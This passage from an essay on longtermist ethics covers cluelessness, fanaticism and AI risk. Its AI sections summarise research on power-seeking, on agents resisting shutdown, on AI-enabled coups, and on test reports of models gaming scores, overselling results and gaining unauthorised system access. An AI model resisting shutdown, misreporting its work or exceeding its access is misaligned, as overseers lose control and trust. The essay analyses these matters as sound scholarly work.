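The good and bad surprises probably won't cancel out. If each one is equally likely to be good or bad, the typical distance of their sum from zero grows in proportion to the square root of their number. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

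She denies that this matters for the decision. For every story in which helping leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does. A reasonable person gives the two stories the same probability, so the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the difference in *expected* value.

This reply assumes that possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects that principle because it can produce contradictions. For example, the chance that an unseen book is red is one half if the options are red and not red, but much lower if the options are all the colours. Greaves answers that the contradictions refute only an unrestricted version of the principle, and that some version must be right, since doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials. Her reply is convincing in the case of the old lady, because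 the two stories there are mirror images.

Other choices have no such symmetry, so the considerations on each side don't cancel out. In what Greaves calls complex cases, there are reasons to expect much better indirect effects from one option, reasons to expect the same from the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Bednets are her main example. Saving children may increase the population, but parents tend to have fewer children when more survive, and studies disagree about how much this offsets the lives saved. A larger population might strain natural resources or speed up invention. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

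Greaves is unsure how much this should trouble anyone. Choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these decisions without being paralysed. She suggests that would-be donors are either more uneasy than they should be or uneasy for some other reason.

### Credences that leave options unranked

One way to represent this kind of ignorance is with imprecise credences, which describe a person's degrees of belief with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function weighs the evidence in a way the person cannot rule out. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates show how different weighings can change which option saves more lives. On their main estimate, AI safety spending saves a trillion lives per $100, and bednets save 0.025. On pessimistic assumptions about AI risk that they reject as unreasonable, and with only 10¹⁴ future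 people, AI safety spending saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets.

A person with precise credences would average the two estimates, and even a one-in-a-trillion weight on the first would be enough to favour AI safety. But someone with imprecise credences may have no weights to average with. One probability function in their set favours AI safety and another favours bednets, so the two options are unranked. They are not tied, because a small bonus, such as saving one more life per million dollars, would break a tie but would not settle this comparison.

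Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable set contains a function as pessimistic as the second one. They concede that this is less clear than the claim that nobody should adopt such a function as a single best estimate. I think the harder problem is the direction of the effect, which their example leaves out. If AI safety work makes catastrophe more likely according to even one function in the set, a larger future lowers the work's expected value under that function.

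In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) drew a more radical conclusion from the same model. He used the maximality rule, on which an option is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. Saving a life is better than granting a wish, all else equal, but bednets might also affect the population, economic growth and the environment, and through them the risk of human extinction. A change in that risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh everything else. If the change is unfavourable on even one reasonable function, it is permissible for an impartial donor to give to Make-A-Wish.

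Mogensen suspects that projects aimed at the far future are no safer, because nobody can observe whether they achieve their ultimate aims. He admits that he cannot prove that credences should be spread so widely, and that he is still inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings. But he cannot find a decision theory that supports those rankings without understating the uncertainty.

The maximality rule has costs of its own. Suppose someone's credence in a claim ranges from 20% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5, yet the rule allows the person to refuse each in turn. Mogensen considers two stricter rules:

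- **The liberal rule** permits only options that come out best on at least one function. This might exclude Make-A-Wish. If bednets look harmful because of overpopulation, for example, family planning should look better than granting wishes. But Mogensen doubts that a reliable alternative exists for every such worry.
- **The maxmin rule** judges each option by its lowest expected value. It recommends taking both bets, but it makes extreme pessimism compulsory.

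*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a post on the EA Forum, raises a different objection. It argues that plausibility declines gradually, with no sharp line between admissible and inadmissible functions. The post objects that under maximality an outlier can decide the verdict, even though a slightly different and equally arbitrary boundary would have excluded it. This is a strong objection to letting one extreme function block a ranking, but it is weaker when functions well inside the set also disagree. *a note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk runs from 45% to 65%, a case where the indecision doesn't depend on an outlier.

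People may also be unaware of the considerations that matter most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spread Christianity by force and overlooked the value of science. They respond to this worry by arguing that a decision-maker can include a catch-all for possibilities nobody has thought of, and can still choose rationally among the known options. This may be right, but it doesn't settle what value to give the catch-all.

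### Setting aside the unknown

Most people would say that a donor should ignore the effects nobody can assess and save the child. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into a theory in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. In their simplest example, distributing bednets gives one child 10 units of value, and granting a wish gives another child 1 unit. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The donor puts the chance of running out at 30% after granting the wish, and at anything from 30% to 80% after distributing bednets. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the bednets, so the donor can't rank the two.

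Bracketing removes the future generations from the comparison, because the donor is clueless about which option is better for them. That leaves 10 against 1, so bednets are the better option. Kollin and colleagues conclude that the approach favours helping people in the near term over longtermism. Bracketing doesn't discount the future, so a far-future effect would still count if its direction were clear. Supporters have since extended the idea to uncertainty between moral theories, so that a theory on which all options are incomparable doesn't leave every option unranked.

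The theory has a bottom-up version, which drops each beneficiary for whom the donor is clueless, and a top-down version, which looks for the largest groups about which the donor is not clueless. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up one can violate the principle that an option is better if it is better however the world turns out. Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone with such preferences might pay for a series of swaps that leads back to the start, though Kollin and colleagues offer a version for sequences of choices that avoids this.

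The verdict also depends on how finely one divides the beneficiaries. If the child saved from malaria and the future generations count as one unit, the donor is clueless about the overall effect on that unit and ignores it. That leaves only the wish, so bracketing favors Make-A-Wish. Kollin and colleagues avoid this result by using small units, such as short episodes in a life or regions of space and time. But a defender of bracketing still has to explain why those are the right units.

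### Fanaticism

Suppose none of these problems arises, and the probabilities are precise and known. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Fanaticism is the view that a chance of a great enough good is better than a modest good that is certain, however small the chance.

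A series of reasonable trades leads to a gamble few people find attractive, with a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives. Someone who can save a thousand lives for certain might trade that for a 99.9% chance of saving a million. They might then keep trading, each time cutting the chance by 0.1% of its current level in return for a prize a thousand times larger. After 10,000 trades the chance of saving anyone is about 0.0045%, and after 20,000 it is about one in 490 million.

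Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas built a paradox on a sequence of this kind. If "better than" is transitive, then A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Anyone who accepts transitivity and every trade must prefer the last gamble to the certain thousand. There are three ways to respond to the paradox, and each is hard to accept.

One option is to accept fanaticism, as Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022. This keeps expected value intact and treats every step in the chain alike. But it also means that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh any certain good. If a stranger promises astronomical benefits in return for a wallet, a fanatic cannot refuse merely because the promise is very unlikely to be true.

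**Rejecting transitivity** allows someone to accept each trade and still refuse the last gamble. But that person could be led through all the trades and would then pay to return to the beginning.

Another option is to refuse a trade at some point in the sequence, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. At that point, no prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in the chance of winning it. According to Greaves and MacAskill's summary, Beckstead and Thomas show that timid views lead to extreme risk aversion in some cases. Such views can also make a choice depend on parts of the world that it cannot affect. Barrett defends a moderate position between fanaticism and ignoring long shots altogether, but any moderate who keeps transitivity must still refuse a trade somewhere.

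The simplest timid policy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This causes trouble when many people act separately. If $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, a $10,000 donation lowers it by one in ten billion. Donors who ignore chances that small will all keep their money, although 100,000 of them together could achieve the full reduction.

Greaves and MacAskill use the larger figure to argue that society can be longtermist without being fanatical. They point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet for the ride. They admit the case is less clear for an individual donor. The comparison also covers only the chance of preventing the catastrophe. Most of the expected value in their main estimate comes from a further chance, perhaps very small, that the future is astronomically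 large.

Tarsney's *Expected Value, to a Point* develops an alternative that avoids a fixed threshold. It starts from stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Taken alone, neither the certain thousand lives nor the one-in-a-trillion gamble dominates the other, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one person and the gamble is more likely to save a million.

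The comparison changes once it includes the value of everything else in the universe, about which the donor is very uncertain. Saving a thousand lives lifts the total past a given level only if the rest of the universe falls short of that level by a thousand lives or less. Winning the gamble does so for any shortfall up to a quintillion. If the uncertainty is wide enough, with enough probability on extreme values, this larger range more than makes up for the small chance of winning. The gamble then gives the total a better chance of reaching any given level than saving the thousand does, and the donor must take it. If the uncertainty is narrow compared with the prize, neither option dominates and the donor may save the thousand.

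This view gives a principled reason to maximise expected value in ordinary cases while allowing people not to in extreme ones. However, Tarsney has to accept that whether a donor is permitted to save a thousand people can depend on how uncertain the donor is about distant galaxies. He thinks background uncertainty is probably great enough to require donors to prioritise reducing existential risk when doing so maximises expected value, but he regards the case as borderline and says other reasonable estimates could reverse the result.

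## How the field has treated risk from AI

Greaves and MacAskill used AI as their example whenever an objection ruled out their others, and much of the field's work has since shifted toward AI. An AI takeover, or a regime that uses AI to stay in power, could leave a huge future population in existence but determine how well it lives, so it matters even on many views on which extinction is neither good nor bad.

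The argument requires such a regime to last. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that it could. Human regimes decay partly because rulers die and their successors want something else. AI systems could store a set of goals exactly, keep copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. An institution run by such systems might pursue the same aims for millions or even trillions of years. This claim about what the technology would allow leaves open whether anyone would build such an institution and whether rivals would let them.

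### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Open Philanthropy tried to quantify the risk from AI in its worldview investigations. In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford it.

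Cotra used biology to set a range for the computation needed to train transformative AI. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person of 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Repeating the evolution of nervous systems would take about 10⁴¹. Cotra put most weight on estimates between these extremes, for neural networks roughly as powerful as a brain. She then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

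In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He divided the route to catastrophe into six claims, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
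| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported a total of about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The method makes it easy to see where people disagree, but small differences at each step can change the total greatly. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own numbers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the total above 75%, while Thorstad put it at 0.00002%.

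In 2021, Tom Davidson published a report on whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop broke when people stopped having more children as they got richer. AI workers could restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them. Davidson thought growth this fast was plausible enough within the century that nobody should confidently dismiss it. In a 2023 report, he estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His median estimate was about three years, and he gave a one-in-four chance that it would take less than one.

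Cotra's original date now looks far too late, and much of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She had assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over a decade, halving every two and a half years makes algorithms 16 times as efficient, while halving every eight months makes them about 33,000 times as efficient.

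Later forecasters also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

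Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so Davidson's growth forecast remains untested. Rapid progress bears mainly on the first two claims in Carlsmith's estimate. Treating both as certain and leaving the other four unchanged raises the estimate to 9.9%. Those four depend on how AI agents behave and how people respond, and high benchmark scores are poor evidence about either.

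### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

Thorstad disputes two supports of the case for AI risk: that AI will improve itself explosively, and that it will seek power over people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the first claim strictly. The general intelligence of self-improving machines must grow at an accelerating rate, and keep doing so until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans and control humanity's fate. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. His five objections are to the growth:

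1. **The claim is extraordinary and needs strong evidence.** Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model of Bostrom's it does so in under 18 months. Fast growth often levels off, too. In 1960 a well-known model of world population projected that it would become infinite by 2026.
2. **Good ideas become harder to find.** Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold.
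3. **One bottleneck is enough to slow everything.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest not at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
4. **Physical limits intervene.** Chips overheat, factories cost billions, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. **Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains.

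Thorstad then argues that the leading defences don't meet this burden. David Chalmers supposes that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, and offers Alan Turing as evidence. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the proportion will hold through many rounds of improvement. Bostrom says intelligence will grow at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Thorstad accepts several of Bostrom's scenarios for rapid improvement, such as training on larger datasets, but thinks they would soon run into diminishing returns.

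The fifth objection is the weakest. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. One candidate is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that this length had been doubling about every seven months, though it is open to dispute whether task length measures intelligence in the relevant sense.

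His second objection is right about the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson worked out that software progress can keep accelerating without extra chips only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. In that case, AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. They thought this condition probably held, but only narrowly, and the evidence was thin.

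Newer evidence is mixed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The most direct study of how much faster AI makes research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation by a small team. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's main estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance probably accounted for some 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

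Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that computing power contributes at its old rate, so a doubling in the pace of AI progress means algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so she guesses that the figure is now about ten. Her calculation includes Thorstad's diminishing returns, which AI has outpaced so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that one of METR's conclusions was that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the most relevant part here, so outsiders can't check it.

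The best evidence for Thorstad comes from Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to improve their scores by chance, and both oversold the results in their write-ups.

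The two findings are compatible, because AI can greatly speed up researchers while people still choose the ideas and check the results. But that dependence on people is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. His reply to Chalmers also applies to METR's finding, since one fast year at one company is weak evidence about growth over several orders of magnitude. Still, he wrote in 2024 that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, and that is hard to maintain now. The case for AI risk also doesn't need an explosion this extreme. Carlsmith's argument requires agents powerful enough to take control, and they might become that powerful well before they exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice.

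### Whether AI would seek power

Carlsmith's third and fourth claims draw support from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all pursue power because it helps with nearly any goal. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this conflates the claims that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, which is by far the strongest. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

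Several researchers have tried to prove parts of the argument mathematically. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that maximises the total value it assigns to them. The agent will strip resources from a region it is indifferent to whenever it can gain more by using them elsewhere. It will do the same to a region it values if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad finds this plausible and unsurprising. The model's designers choose how much weight each region gets, and they could give the region containing humans a very large weight.

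Alexander Turner and colleagues instead considered how many possible goals would give an AI reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose shutdown leads to one final state and staying on gives access to three others. If the rewards are shuffled at random among the four states, reaching the best one requires staying on three times out of four. In this sense, the best choice for most goals is to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that developers don't pick goals at random.

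He also objects that theorems of this kind treat the agent as clever enough to defeat humanity yet simple enough to fit basic models of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They also leave out moral understanding and motivation. Finally, he argues that some of the threats may have easy fixes. For example, an agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic, and give less weight to actions for which that probability is low.

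These objections show that the theorems don't prove AI is dangerous. They are less effective against Carlsmith, whose argument requires only that some misaligned systems seek power. The proposed fix also assumes that developers can reliably make an agent follow such a rule. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that it may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, extends his criticism from the theorems to the leading defences of instrumental convergence. Behaviour in tests is now more informative than the theorems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access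 to real outside systems. These cases are evidence of harmful conduct, but not of a drive for power over humanity.

### The shutdown problem

An AI that people can always switch off is much less dangerous, whatever its goals. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that show why such an AI is hard to design. Agents that meet a few ordinary-looking rationality conditions will often try to press the shutdown button or stop others from pressing it, even when they must give up something they value to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Making the agent indifferent to shutdown doesn't solve this, because any small advantage to shutting down or staying on ends the indifference.

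Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent would prefer earning more to earning less over 100 days, but would have no preference between any 100-day trajectory and any 200-day one. As with the unranked options in the discussion of cluelessness, adding a small bonus to one would not make the agent prefer it.

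Suppose an agent running a business has a 50% chance of early shutdown. It will earn 10 if shutdown comes early and 20 if it comes late. It can spend 1 on guards for the shutdown button, which reduces the chance of early shutdown to 10%. An agent that maximises expected earnings hires the guards, because it expects to earn 18 with them and 15 without. Thornley's agent compares trajectories of equal length. Guards leave it with 9 instead of 10 if shutdown comes early and 19 instead of 20 if it comes late, so it does not hire them.

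Thornley and colleagues first tested the idea in 2024 with simple agents that collected coins on small grids. An agent could press a button to delay shutdown and get extra moves. The researchers reduced the reward whenever an agent kept repeating the same number of moves before shutdown, so it did best by varying that number and collecting as many coins as possible each time. Agents trained this way chose between the lengths almost at random and collected nearly the maximum for each. Agents trained with ordinary rewards collected coins just as well but almost always chose the same length.

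This shows that the training method can produce the intended behaviour in a very simple setting. A capable general-purpose agent might not keep the disposition in unfamiliar situations. Thornley's agent also has no reason to refuse protection from shutdown when accepting it requires no sacrifice, and it may still harm people to gain more within a given length of time.

### What governments should pay

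Shulman and Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that the case for funding this kind of work need not depend on future generations. They used the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety and pollution. They judged that the United States could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion, through work on AI, pandemics and other threats. With 330 million Americans at risk, that would save 330,000 American lives in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. US agencies commonly pay around $10 million to save a statistical life.

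The 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement, informed partly by Ord's estimates of risk. But at $10 million per life, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by only 0.012 points. Thorstad's argument about short futures doesn't affect the result, because the calculation counts only people alive now.

Shulman and Thornley also had a political reason for this approach. Strong longtermism could demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which a democratic government can't impose. They thought a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would be acceptable to voters and achieve most of the same reduction in risk.

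The argument is much weaker for a donor who can spend money anywhere. If the programme protected all eight billion people alive, it would save a life for about $50,000, more than ten times what it costs to save one with bednets. A government that spends only on its own citizens should still fund it, but an impartial philanthropist would prefer it to malaria prevention only if they also counted the value of future lives.

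### Forethought and better futures

Forethought, the successor to MacAskill's foundation, assumes that the decisive period may be close. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Governments would then have to decide quickly about new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be a mistake to leave all of these decisions to future AI advisers, since some will come before good advisers exist.

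Concentrated power is one of the group's main worries. Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but that AI could replace them. A leader might command AI systems built to be loyal to him, a developer might build secret loyalties into systems that others use, or a small group might have sole access to the most capable models. This danger doesn't require misaligned AI, because the systems could be doing exactly what their controllers want.

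MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) has more radical implications for priorities. He treats the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the share of the best achievable future it reaches if it does. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation achieves 10% of what it could, making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising the 10% to 100% would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

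This argument depends mostly on the 10% figure. If a free and prosperous civilisation would instead achieve 90% of what is possible, making survival certain adds 0.18 and perfecting the future adds only 0.08. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the lower figure by arguing that a single moral error, such as ignoring the interests of digital minds, could eliminate most of the possible value. That is plausible if value keeps growing in proportion to resources, but if it levels off, a decent future could come close to the best one.

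A larger problem may be harder to make progress on. Preventing extinction has a clear aim and a lasting result, but people disagree about what the best future would be, and later generations may undo what this one arranges, which is the cluelessness problem again. MacAskill's answer is to favour steps that look good on many moral views, such as preventing coups and delaying irreversible decisions about space. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about techno-utopian definitions of catastrophe also applies, since the calculation measures every society against an ideal that few people share. Someone who rejects that ideal can still support Forethought's work against coups, but has much less reason to rank it above preventing extinction.
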